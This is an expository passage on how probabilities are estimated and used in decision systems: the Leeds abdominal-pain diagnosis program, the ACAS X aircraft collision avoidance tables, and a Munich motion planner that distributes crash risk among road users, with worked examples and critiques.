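The researchers compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had the computer. The accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The share of inflamed appendices that had perforated before surgeons removed them fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The program's own accuracy was far lower than in 1971. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Doctors had left out some cases they considered obvious, but including these raised the figure only to a little over 70%. Adams and colleagues thought the drop understandable, because registrars had examined the patients in 1971 and more junior doctors did so in the later study. If they are right, poorer observations outweighed the advantage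 of having ten times as many past patients. But the hospitals and the database had changed too, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Much of the doctors' improvement had nothing to do with probabilities. In four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different kinds of help. A structured form for recording the findings, without a computer, raised initial accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors with both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, so more than half of the gain came from the form. In an earlier follow-up in Leeds, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks found that the proportion of appendices that perforated before operation fell from 36% to 4% during their trial, then moved back towards the old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that doctors had benefited from the constant feedback and the discipline of describing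 patients to a computer.

Hasman confirms that other hospitals could use the program successfully, but describes several obstacles. One is that hospitals receive different patients, depending on who refers them. In the baseline period of the multicentre study, 51% of patients with acute abdominal pain at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross Hospital in London. If a patient's findings are three times as probable with a specific disease as with non-specific pain, the probability of a specific disease is about 74% in Leeds and 60% at Whipps Cross. A surgeon who operates when this probability reaches 70% would operate on the patient in Leeds but not in London. Each hospital can correct for this fairly easily by counting its own patients, because Bayes' theorem keeps the proportion of patients with each disease separate from the frequencies of the findings.

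Doctors in different places interpreted the same terms differently, which is harder to correct and changes the frequency of a finding in each disease. Hasman warns that this could make the program dangerous, and says that new sites had to do much extra work, such as training their clinicians, before they could make the best use of it.

Someone also had to decide which patients the program was suitable for. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) began with 1,537 patients who came to the Leeds department with what seemed to be acute abdominal pain. They excluded 341 because the pain had lasted longer than a week, was incidental to another condition or had already gone. The program analysed the remaining 1,196. Without doctors, it would have needed its own way to recognise the other 341, because Bayes' theorem divides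 the probability among the listed diseases even when the patient has none of them.

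## Aircraft collision avoidance: probabilities from radar records

While the Leeds team had records of 600 earlier patients, the designers of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, had nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. In the last minute before a possible collision, either system can issue advice to climb, descend or level off, and nobody checks the advice before the pilot hears it.

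Even these records contain hardly any collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the current rate for jet transports as about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so this is about one collision every eight or nine years. Developers therefore work with near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Those are rare too, so developers simulate them using radar records of ordinary flight.

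TCAS extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line, rather than using probabilities in this way, and checks whether the two will soon pass too close. If so, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Many hand-written rules deal with flights that depart from the projection. The rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew descended on a controller's instructions although TCAS had told them to climb, and hit an aircraft whose crew was following TCAS. The rules are also hard to revise. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last revision, version 7.1, took nearly six years although it contained only a few changes.

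ACAS X weights the possible paths of each aircraft by their probabilities. A system that planned for the worst path each aircraft might take would alert so often that pilots might stop complying.

### From a decision process to a table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011) describes the early version that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a problem in which someone acts repeatedly and each action has a partly random result. The model consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs.

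In the simplest model, a state consists of the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory, including how soon the pilot will act on it. Dividing these quantities into steps, such as 100 ft of altitude and one second of time, gives 8.7 million states. The possible actions are to issue one of the advisories or none. A transition probability is the probability that one state will follow another a second later, given the action. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

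On a single scale, a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1, an alert 0.01, reversing an advisory between climb and descend 0.01, and strengthening an advisory 0.009. Each second without an alert reduces the total penalty by 0.0001. As a rough rule, an alert is therefore worth giving if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

A technique called dynamic programming then finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically and 0 if they are not. For a state s with k seconds to go, the expected cost of an action a is

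Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)

where C is the immediate cost, T is the transition probability to each possible next state s′, and Jₖ₋₁(s′) is the cost of the best action there. Suppose that a descend advisory leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a cost of 0.002 and with probability 0.1 to one with a cost of 0.03. Its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.0018 + 0.003 = 0.0148. If giving no advisory makes the two states equally likely, it costs 0.016, so descending is better. The computer stores these costs, moves back one second and repeats the calculation.

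The prototype's table took less than a minute to compute. In flight, the system only has to look up the aircraft's current state in the table and select the action with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for climbing. The system therefore issued an alert because of a difference of 0.001, equivalent to a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of a near collision.

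Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still some time before a possible collision, the best action is often to delay the alert, because it isn't yet clear which aircraft will end up higher and an early alert might send the pilot the wrong way.

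### When the sensors are uncertain

So far the method assumes that the aircraft's computer has the exact state, which it never does. In the prototype's model of the TCAS sensor, the standard deviation of the error is 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and altitude reports come in steps of 25 ft. This uncertainty makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer keeps a probability for each state the aircraft might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem with every measurement. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

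Solving such a problem exactly is usually infeasible, so ACAS X uses an approximation called QMDP. It looks up the penalty for each action in every state, weights the penalties by the probabilities of the states, and takes the action with the lowest average. Suppose there is a 60% probability that the intruder will pass safely, in which case the penalty is zero for silence and 0.010 for descending. In the other state, which has a 40% probability, the penalties are 0.050 for silence and 0.012 for descending. The averages are 0.020 for silence and 0.0108 for descending, so the system alerts, whereas a system that acted only on the most likely state would stay silent.

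QMDP assumes the state will become fully known one second later. Climbing or descending hardly affects how well the sensors locate the intruder, so this assumption is more suitable here than it would be for a machine that could act to learn more. In simulations based on radar records, realistic sensor error raised the share of encounters with an alert from 11.6% to 20.1%. Near collisions rose proportionally less, from about 61 to 70 per million encounters.

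The belief state also covers whether the pilot has begun to respond to an advisory. Just after a first advisory, the prototype assigns a probability of 5/6 that the pilot has not. This probability falls if the aircraft's vertical speed then changes as advised.

### Which numbers came from radar

Researchers used the radar tracks to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close to one another. They extracted encounters from the tracks and fitted a Bayesian network, the type of diagram Heckerman recommended for medicine. One part of the network gives the probabilities of starting conditions, using sixteen variables that include airspace class, aircraft type and speed. A second part gives the probability of each change in turn rate and vertical speed from one moment to the next. A computer can draw millions of artificial encounters from the model,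 including dangerous ones that nobody has recorded.

For the 2011 prototype, however, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used these encounters to test the table. To compute it, they assumed that each aircraft changes its vertical speed at random, with accelerations that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². They noted that this figure could be estimated from radar data. To keep the computation small, they reduced the distribution to five cases: a probability of 1/3 that neither aircraft accelerates, and 1/6 for each of the four cases in which one aircraft accelerates up or down. Katz and colleagues still describe random accelerations of this kind as the assumption behind the ACAS X table.

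The prototype's designers also assumed the probabilities for the pilot's response. Radar records showed that pilots vary in how quickly and how strongly they respond, but the designers did not derive the probabilities by counting those responses. They gave the pilot a 1/6 chance of starting to respond in each second, so that the average delay would be five seconds, as TCAS assumes. This leaves a 16% chance that the pilot has still not responded after ten one-second steps. For a changed advisory, the chance is 1/4 per second, which makes the average delay three seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested that records from aircraft with TCAS could supply a more realistic model.

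They also wrote that they had chosen the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", although they kept the cost of an alert low compared with that of a near collision. Radar records could not have supplied these costs, which express how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent one near collision.

### Results against TCAS

The usual measure of safety is the collision risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.05 means that the system makes near collisions 95% less likely, counting any that it causes.

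| Evaluation | Risk with TCAS | Risk with the new logic | Change in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos | 143 near collisions per million encounters | 70 per million | from 50% to 20% of encounters |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | risk ratio 0.0896 | risk ratio 0.0480 | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues | risk ratio 0.0360 | risk ratio 0.0148 | 50% or 59% fewer |

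Holland and colleagues give both figures for the reduction in alerts. In each evaluation, the new logic cut the risk by about half or more, with far fewer alerts. The risk ratio for TCAS fell from 0.0896 to 0.0360 between the last two evaluations, so the ratio depends heavily on the test conditions, and only comparisons within the same test are very informative.

The reductions in alerts in the last two rows warrant more caution than the reductions in risk. They come largely from replaying more than 100,000 real encounters that were in the data because TCAS had alerted, so the sample excluded any encounter in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The 2011 comparison also shows a large reduction, and it doesn't have this problem because its encounters came from the encounter model.

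### When the assumptions are wrong

A table that is optimal for the assumed aircraft behavior may perform poorly if real aircraft behave differently. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this by computing a table for accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², then varying the true value in simulation from 0 to 15 ft/s². The new logic did worse as the true value rose above 8 ft/s², but it had fewer near collisions than TCAS across the whole range.

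The new logic's advantage over TCAS was much smaller when the test did not share the table's assumptions. Both tests used perfect sensors. When aircraft accelerated randomly, as the table assumed, the new logic allowed 1 near collision per million encounters, compared with 61 for TCAS. Under the radar-based encounter model, it allowed about 61 per million, compared with 154 for TCAS. Part of the difference may be due to the penalty for an alert, which was ten times higher in the second test and made alerts less likely. Still, a designer who had tested the table only on the kind of encounter it was computed for would have expected it to reduce near collisions by a factor of about 60, rather than 2.5.

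Robust dynamic programming can guard against such errors by using several sets of transition probabilities instead of one. The computer calculates the expected cost of each action under each set and uses the highest. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried this method on a simpler version of the logic, with accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s². On radar-based encounters, near collisions fell from 8.75 to 2.95 per 10,000, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93.2% to 96.3%. Raising the cost of an alert to 0.1 then reduced that share to 83.1% but increased near collisions to 29 per 10,000, still well below the 113 for TCAS.

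A table computed on the assumption that pilots always respond after a fixed delay also led to more near collisions when the simulated pilots' responses varied. Tables computed with variable delays were less sensitive to this variation. The designers tried two such versions. In one, a pilot who misses a change of advisory stops manoeuvring, and in the other, the pilot continues with the old manoeuvre. The two performed about equally well, but neither includes a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises, as happened at Überlingen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which describes a search for likely failures of ACAS X, took the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres from the radar-based model but left random variation in their responses to advisories for future work.

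### Tuning the table until experts accepted it

Low risk and few alerts were not enough to make the system acceptable to pilots. Holland and colleagues describe how the team went through nine versions in fifteen months, computing a table, simulating it, showing the results to experts and then changing the costs for the next version. The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten in one 21-second sequence of alerts. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did. Pilots dislike this manoeuvre even when it is the safest one.

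The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. They also raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the difference between the pilot's current vertical speed and the advised one. By the ninth version, reversals were about two thirds below the TCAS level and crossings were 53% below it.

Developers could adjust the probabilities as well as the costs. Holland and colleagues give details only of changes to the costs, but they describe the developers' work as choosing both models and costs to meet the system's objectives. In the 2011 experiments, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the standard deviation of the assumed accelerations from 0 to 15 ft/s² and the cost of an alert from 0 to 1. They expected that replaying recorded encounters would help them tune the model and choose the costs.

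Changing a cost can have the same effect on alerts as changing a probability, because the table contains only sums of their products. Suppose an alert would really lower the probability of a near collision by 1.5 percentage points, but the model's estimate is 0.75. If an alert costs 0.01, the system wrongly gives no alert. Halving the cost to 0.005 makes the system give the alert, but the probability is still wrong. In the experiments, assuming larger accelerations produced more alerts and fewer near collisions, and so did lowering the cost of an alert. Experts who approve the alerts are therefore approving the combination of costs and probabilities, and their approval is not evidence that the probabilities are right. Ramsey's method for deriving probabilities from choices has the same limitation, which is why he needed the utilities first.

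Changing one penalty cannot correct every error, because halving the penalty for an alert helps where the model understates the danger but does harm where it overstates it. Aircraft approaching parallel runways fly close together on purpose, and the 2012 logic did not model these approaches. It issued 2,783 more advisories for them than TCAS did, an increase of more than a third. The developers then made a separate table for this operation, called ACAS Xo, which in effect put these flights in their own reference class.

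Most of the probabilities inside the table cannot be called objective, at least in the published prototype. They are designers' judgements about accelerations and pilots, kept because the resulting advice performed well. The risk ratio has a better claim to objectivity. Although it is a model probability, it is derived from recorded flights and does not include the costs, so a designer cannot improve it just by declaring near collisions less serious. Katz and colleagues note that many of the encounter models are public, which lets other people repeat such a test. However, the ratio depends on the assumed pilot response, and the developers used the same encounter model in every round of tuning, which may have made the final figures too favourable. A separate European encounter model provided an additional check.

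### Unmanned aircraft and missing records

Less recorded flight data is available for the versions of ACAS X designed for unmanned and unconventional aircraft. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a summary from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and urban air taxis. These aircraft often cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so their versions can also advise turns. Advising turns requires a second table, based on range, bearing, heading and horizontal speed.

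For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller's intervention, the encounter models sample each path separately and then combine two into an encounter, assuming that neither path depends on the other. Developers have used infrastructure maps as well as radar to estimate where small unmanned aircraft are likely to fly, and Katz and colleagues say that developers must rely on expert knowledge for some new types of aircraft. Developers can also design test cases. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses one set of encounters sampled from the nine months of radar data and another constructed to test a hovering aircraft against an intruder that may be loitering, passing through, landing or taking off.

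For airliners, designers can check their assumptions against recorded flights. Where experts also supply the encounter model, a low risk ratio shows only that the table works in the airspace those experts expect. If they underestimate how often delivery drones turn suddenly, for example, the table and its test can contain the same mistake, and running more simulations will not reveal it.

According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X family as a whole had become an accepted international standard by October 2025. The rules still required TCAS on airliners. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use well after ACAS X is introduced, so the two systems coordinate in the same way. One aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb".

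## A motion planner that distributes crash risk

Both crews benefit when ACAS X keeps two aircraft apart, but a driverless car often cannot move away from one person without moving closer to another. Suppose it is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left raises the risk to its occupants, because the truck is much heavier, and moving right raises the risk to the cyclist. The motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path over the next few seconds, therefore distributes risk among people even if its designers never thought about it.

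*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that deliberately distributes crash risk. The three worked at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper in 2023. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the derivations and corrects one of the formulas. Later researchers have reused parts of the planner or started from what they saw as its faults.

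### From sampled paths to one choice

The planner repeats a cycle of four steps. It first generates candidate paths by combining several sideways positions with several target speeds, and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. Every path covers the next two seconds. Geisslinger tried longer periods and found they took more computing time without much improvement.

In the second step, the planner sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths the car physically cannot drive, and the second contains those that lead to a collision. The third contains paths that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid paths. The planner then calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that isn't empty. For valid paths, the cost covers risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car gets to its destination). If no path is valid,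 the cost covers only risk. The car follows the lowest-cost path for one time step.

### The collision probability

The risk to a road user is the collision probability p multiplied by the estimated harm H, so it is that person's expected harm. To find p, the planner needs to predict where everyone else will be. A neural network does this for a vehicle from up to two seconds of its past positions, the past positions of the road users around it and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, the network outputs a most likely position, a standard deviation in each direction and a correlation. Together these define a normal distribution in two dimensions, which is like a bell-shaped hill of probability on the road surface. The planner calculates how much of the hill lies under its own car:

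p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the height of the hill at each point, and the integral covers the rectangle the car would occupy at that moment. The planner uses three such hills, for the front, centre and rear of the other vehicle, to allow for its length.

The result depends heavily on the standard deviations. Suppose the network predicts that a pedestrian will be 2.5 m from the near side of the car, with a standard deviation of 1 m in that direction. If we treat the pedestrian as a point level with the car, the probability that they are in its way is about 0.006. With a standard deviation of 0.8 m it would be about 0.0009, and with 1.2 m about 0.019. So p varies by a factor of about 20 even though the most likely position stays the same.

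Training pushes the standard deviations towards the right size, because Geisslinger's loss function penalises both overconfident predictions and needlessly vague ones. But most of the training data lie near the centre of the predicted distribution, while small collision probabilities come from its tails. Those probabilities therefore depend largely on the designers' choice of a normal distribution, which is questionable for some road users. A pedestrian at the kerb usually either waits or steps out, so the prediction needs one peak on the pavement and another in the road, but a normal distribution has only one.

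### From harm to a single risk

The estimate of harm starts from the change in velocity that a road user A undergoes in a collision with B:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The planner converts this change into a number between 0 and 1:

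H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from a US government database of crashes using logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted one model for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection. The term c_area depends on the point of impact. In the records, a crash on the driver's side was worse than the same crash on the other side simply because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so they set c_area to be equal for both sides.

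The authors measure severity by the probability, estimated by the regression, of an injury of level three or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. H is therefore a probability too, and p × H is roughly the probability of a collision that seriously injures the person. A death counts the same as any other injury at level three or above. This fits the authors' decision not to rank death against lifelong disability. They also left out age, gender and damage to property. The reference class is less obviously suitable, because all the crashes happened in the United States but the authors also tested the planner on European and Chinese roads.

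Each path now has a series of risks for each person, one for every moment, and the planner keeps only the highest:

R = max over time of p × H

Adding up the risks at each moment would count the same danger repeatedly. If a cyclist has a 0.01 probability of being in the car's way at each of ten successive moments, these probabilities probably refer to the same possible crash. The probability of at least one collision is 0.01 if the collisions at different moments are completely dependent and about 0.096 if they are independent. The true value is in between, so with constant harm the maximum can only understate the risk. Geisslinger calls the maximum an approximation and explains that a better one is not possible because the network's output does not include how the errors at different moments are related.

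### The maximum acceptable risk

The limit on risk, R_max, is meant for choices such as whether to overtake a cyclist. If overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If R_max is 0.001 and the cyclist's H is 0.5, the decision threshold for p is 0.002, and the car may overtake if p is at or below it.

The braking threshold of 0.005 in the earlier example followed from the costs of braking and of a collision. R_max has no such derivation, and Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for it. They think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. They take today's accident rates with human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from driverless cars.

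Converting an accident rate into a value for R_max would not be simple, because the limit applies to one two-second path and people usually count accidents per hour or per kilometre. An hour contains 1,800 two-second stretches, so a car that drove at an R_max of 0.0001 throughout would have about a 16% chance of causing or suffering a serious injury within the hour, if the stretches were independent. The limit is only reasonable if the car rarely comes near it, and the planner does not track how often it does.

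A car may also have no path below the limit. The planner then compares the remaining paths by risk alone, and may swerve towards whichever person adds least to its cost function. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars in crash situations should brake by default rather than take evasive action. A car that only brakes does not have to estimate whether swerving is more likely to hurt the pedestrian or the occupant, but it gives up any chance of escaping by swerving.

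### Four principles in one cost

The risk cost combines four principles. Geisslinger and other colleagues proposed a cost function with three of them in 2021, and the Munich planner adds the fourth, responsibility.

The Bayes principle is to minimize total risk. Its term, J_B, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of people. The equality principle is to keep people's risks similar, and J_E is the average difference in risk over all pairs of people. The maximin principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, is to minimize the worst harm, regardless of p. J_M is the highest H on the path, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Without the power, J_M would usually be far larger than the other terms, which contain small probabilities. If γ were 10, for example, a harm of 0.6 would count as about 0.006.

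Geisslinger's thesis gives three imaginary choices, each with two people, to show that none of these principles is acceptable alone.

| Option A | Option B | Bayes | Equality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, no risk for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 1.0 for each | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, no risk for the other | B | A | B |
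| Certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | B | B | A |

In the second row, the equality principle selects the greatest possible harm for both people because they then have the same risk.

The responsibility principle reduces the weight of people who create the danger. Each person has a value r between 0 and 1, and J_R is the sum of r × R over everyone. To set r, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. A cyclist gets a positive r if a possible collision lies outside the cyclist's area, because the cyclist would have to break a rule for it to happen. Cars and trucks always get a small positive r because of their mass. The authors leave the exact values to future research and acknowledge that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

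The whole risk cost is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the w's are weights. The preprint prints J_B in place of J_R at the end, so that the first and last terms would cancel, but its text shows that J_R is meant. Even with this correction, the preprint's definitions contain a more serious problem. J_B divides by the number of people and J_R does not. With two people, one of whom has an r of 0.6, that person's risk enters these two terms with a weight of w_B × (0.5 − 0.6), which is negative. The cost would then fall as the danger to that person rose. Geisslinger's thesis warns against exactly this outcome and divides J_R by the number of people as well. The weight becomes w_B × (1 − r) / n, which is always positive.

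### Two paths with the same total risk

Suppose the car has to pass between a pedestrian and a parked, empty van. Hitting the pedestrian would cause the pedestrian harm of 0.6, and hitting the van would cause the car's only occupant harm of 0.2. Path A goes closer to the pedestrian and path B closer to the van.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0060 | 0.004 × 0.6 = 0.0024 |
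| Risk to the occupant | 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004 | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0040 |
| Total risk | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Bayes term | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Equality term | 0.0056 | 0.0016 |
| Highest harm | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Bayes term is the same on both paths. So is the maximin term, because it does not depend on p and the worst possible harm is 0.6 either way. Only the equality term differs, and it favours path B. With equal weights on the Bayes and equality terms, path A scores 0.0088 and path B 0.0048, where lower is better.

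If the car used the Bayes term alone, any reduction in the estimate of 0.01 for the pedestrian on path A would make the car choose that path. With the equality term, the estimate has to fall by almost half, to below about 0.0056, but a small change in the network's prediction would be enough to cause this. If the network's sideways standard deviation were 9% smaller, the estimate would fall to about 0.0053. The pedestrian's probability on path B would fall too, from 0.004 to about 0.0018, but the car would still switch to path A.

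If the smaller standard deviation is wrong and the figures in the table are right, the error doesn't change the total expected harm, which is 0.0064 on both paths. But it raises the pedestrian's risk from 0.0024 to 0.0060 and lowers the occupant's by the same amount. In the earlier braking example, anyone could measure the damage from a bad estimate by adding up the extra harm. But a planner that distributes risk can make errors that don't change any total, and a developer would find them only by comparing predicted and actual injuries separately for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants.

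### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their paper, but only as an example. For his thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey to find out which weights people would choose. Each question offered two options, each giving a probability and size of harm for two people. In the first option of one question, one person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other is safe. In the second option, one person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other has a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options. Equality favours the second option and maximin favours the first, so the answer shows which principle matters more to the respondent. Nine such answers narrow down the three weights. This is Ramsey's method in reverse, since the probabilities are given and the values are worked out from the choices.

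After he removed people who had answered too fast, 247 respondents remained. On average they gave the Bayes principle a weight of 53.5%, maximin 34.7% and equality 11.7%. With these weights, the car in the example would still choose path B, but it would switch to path A once the pedestrian estimate fell below about 0.0080.

Respondents varied widely around the averages, and their weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points. Four fifths of the respondents were men, and most respondents were German and aged between 20 and 30. A more representative sample would solve only part of the problem, because the survey used large, round probabilities so that people could understand it. Someone who accepts a 20% chance of severe harm to one person to spare another may think differently when the probabilities are 0.4% and 1%. The questions also used unadjusted harm values, whereas the planner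 can raise them to a power, γ. If γ is greater than 1, a maximin weight of 34.7% represents a different trade-off in the car from the one respondents made.

### The simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some are recordings of real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally but left out the responsibility principle. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one ignored risk.

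Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the authors compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard one for every group. The ethical planner gave the car about the same risk as the selfish one, but gave other road users considerably less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The authors describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, in which the vulnerable users' risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the higher risks, because a collision harms them more.

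The simulated accidents only partly agreed with this. The total harm to other road users from actual collisions in the simulation was about the same with the ethical and the selfish planner, although the ethical planner's calculated risks had been clearly lower. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. If the number of accidents is the problem, more simulations would eventually show the benefit, but if the model is inaccurate, the ethical planner may be reducing a number that doesn't correspond closely to injuries. The published comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

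There are reasons to give the accidents more weight than the calculated risks. The ethical planner had an advantage on calculated risk because it chose its paths by minimising nearly the same quantity. The early ACAS X table had a similar advantage in the test that shared its assumptions. Choosing the 100 highest values also tends to select cases in which the estimate was too high. However, the accidents are imperfect evidence too, because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, whereas a real cyclist would often brake or swerve.

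The authors also acknowledge that their p includes only uncertainty about where other people will go. A real car may also fail to detect a pedestrian, place them half a metre from their true position, or not follow its own planned path exactly. ACAS X, by comparison, accounts for its sensor errors when choosing an action. Leaving such errors out will usually make the hill of probability too narrow, and the two-path example shows that even a slight narrowing can change who bears the risk.

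### The objection to combining the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), published in the same journal as the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

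The second point is true, but Geisslinger would agree with it. In his three imaginary choices the principles conflict, and he uses them to argue that a planner needs several principles. The disagreement is over whether a weighted sum is a good way to settle these conflicts. A sum always gives an answer, even where the principles' original defenders would say that one consideration overrides the other. It also makes the answer depend on scales that have no ethical meaning, such as the choice of γ.

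The first point is strongest for maximin. Rawls wanted fair rules for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, but the planner applies his idea to two seconds of driving. Maximin also ignores how likely the worst harm is, even though the network has just estimated this. Geisslinger himself reports the criticism that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off.

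### Later estimates of probability and risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, kept the Munich harm model and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms, but changed how the car calculates p. Their method first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap when both follow their most likely paths. If they don't, p is zero. If they do, the method measures how far apart the two centres are in relation to the uncertainty of the prediction, a quantity called the Mahalanobis distance, D, and sets

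p = e^(−D²/2)

This is faster than simulating many random outcomes, but the result is not really the probability of a collision. For the earlier example of a pedestrian 2.5 m from the side of the car, the method gives exactly zero instead of 0.006, so leaving more room does not lower the risk the planner computes. When the predicted centres coincide, it gives 1, however uncertain the prediction is. For a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, and a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, the probability that a pedestrian is within the car's rectangle is then only about 0.14. Li and Okhrin reasonably call their number "proximity-based". It can still be useful for training if it is higher in more dangerous situations, but multiplying it by H does not give an expected harm.

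In the experiments, the network predicts only vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers took the paths these people actually followed in the recordings and added random noise. The researchers therefore chose how much uncertainty to assign to the most vulnerable road users. A car on the road would not have the true future paths to start from.

Their software also uses the probabilities at a different stage, in the risk cost that guides its training. It learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator with recorded traffic. Risky moments are rare in the recordings, so the training repeats them more often. Once trained, the software chooses a speed and position directly from what is around the car. Unlike with the Munich planner, nobody can look up the p behind a particular manoeuvre. A separate reward for ordinary driving also contains judgements, subtracting 15 points for hitting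 a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, tried instead to make the estimate more accurate. They object that some earlier methods use formulas tuned to particular data, that others represent a vehicle by one large circle, and that random sampling takes too long. They cover each vehicle with several smaller overlapping circles and calculate the probability that any circle on one vehicle touches any circle on the other. The calculation allows for uncertainty about the other vehicle's direction and speed as well as its position. Because the circles cover slightly more area than the vehicles, the calculated probability can be too high but never too low, provided the predicted distributions are right.

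Different pairs of circles can have different severities, so a front-to-side crash can count as worse than a rear-end crash. The method averages severity over all possible collisions, whereas the Munich planner multiplies p by a single H. The results can differ when the speed is uncertain. If severity grows with the square of the speed, and the other vehicle is equally likely to be travelling at 5 or 15 m/s, the average severity is 25% higher than the severity at the average speed of 10 m/s.

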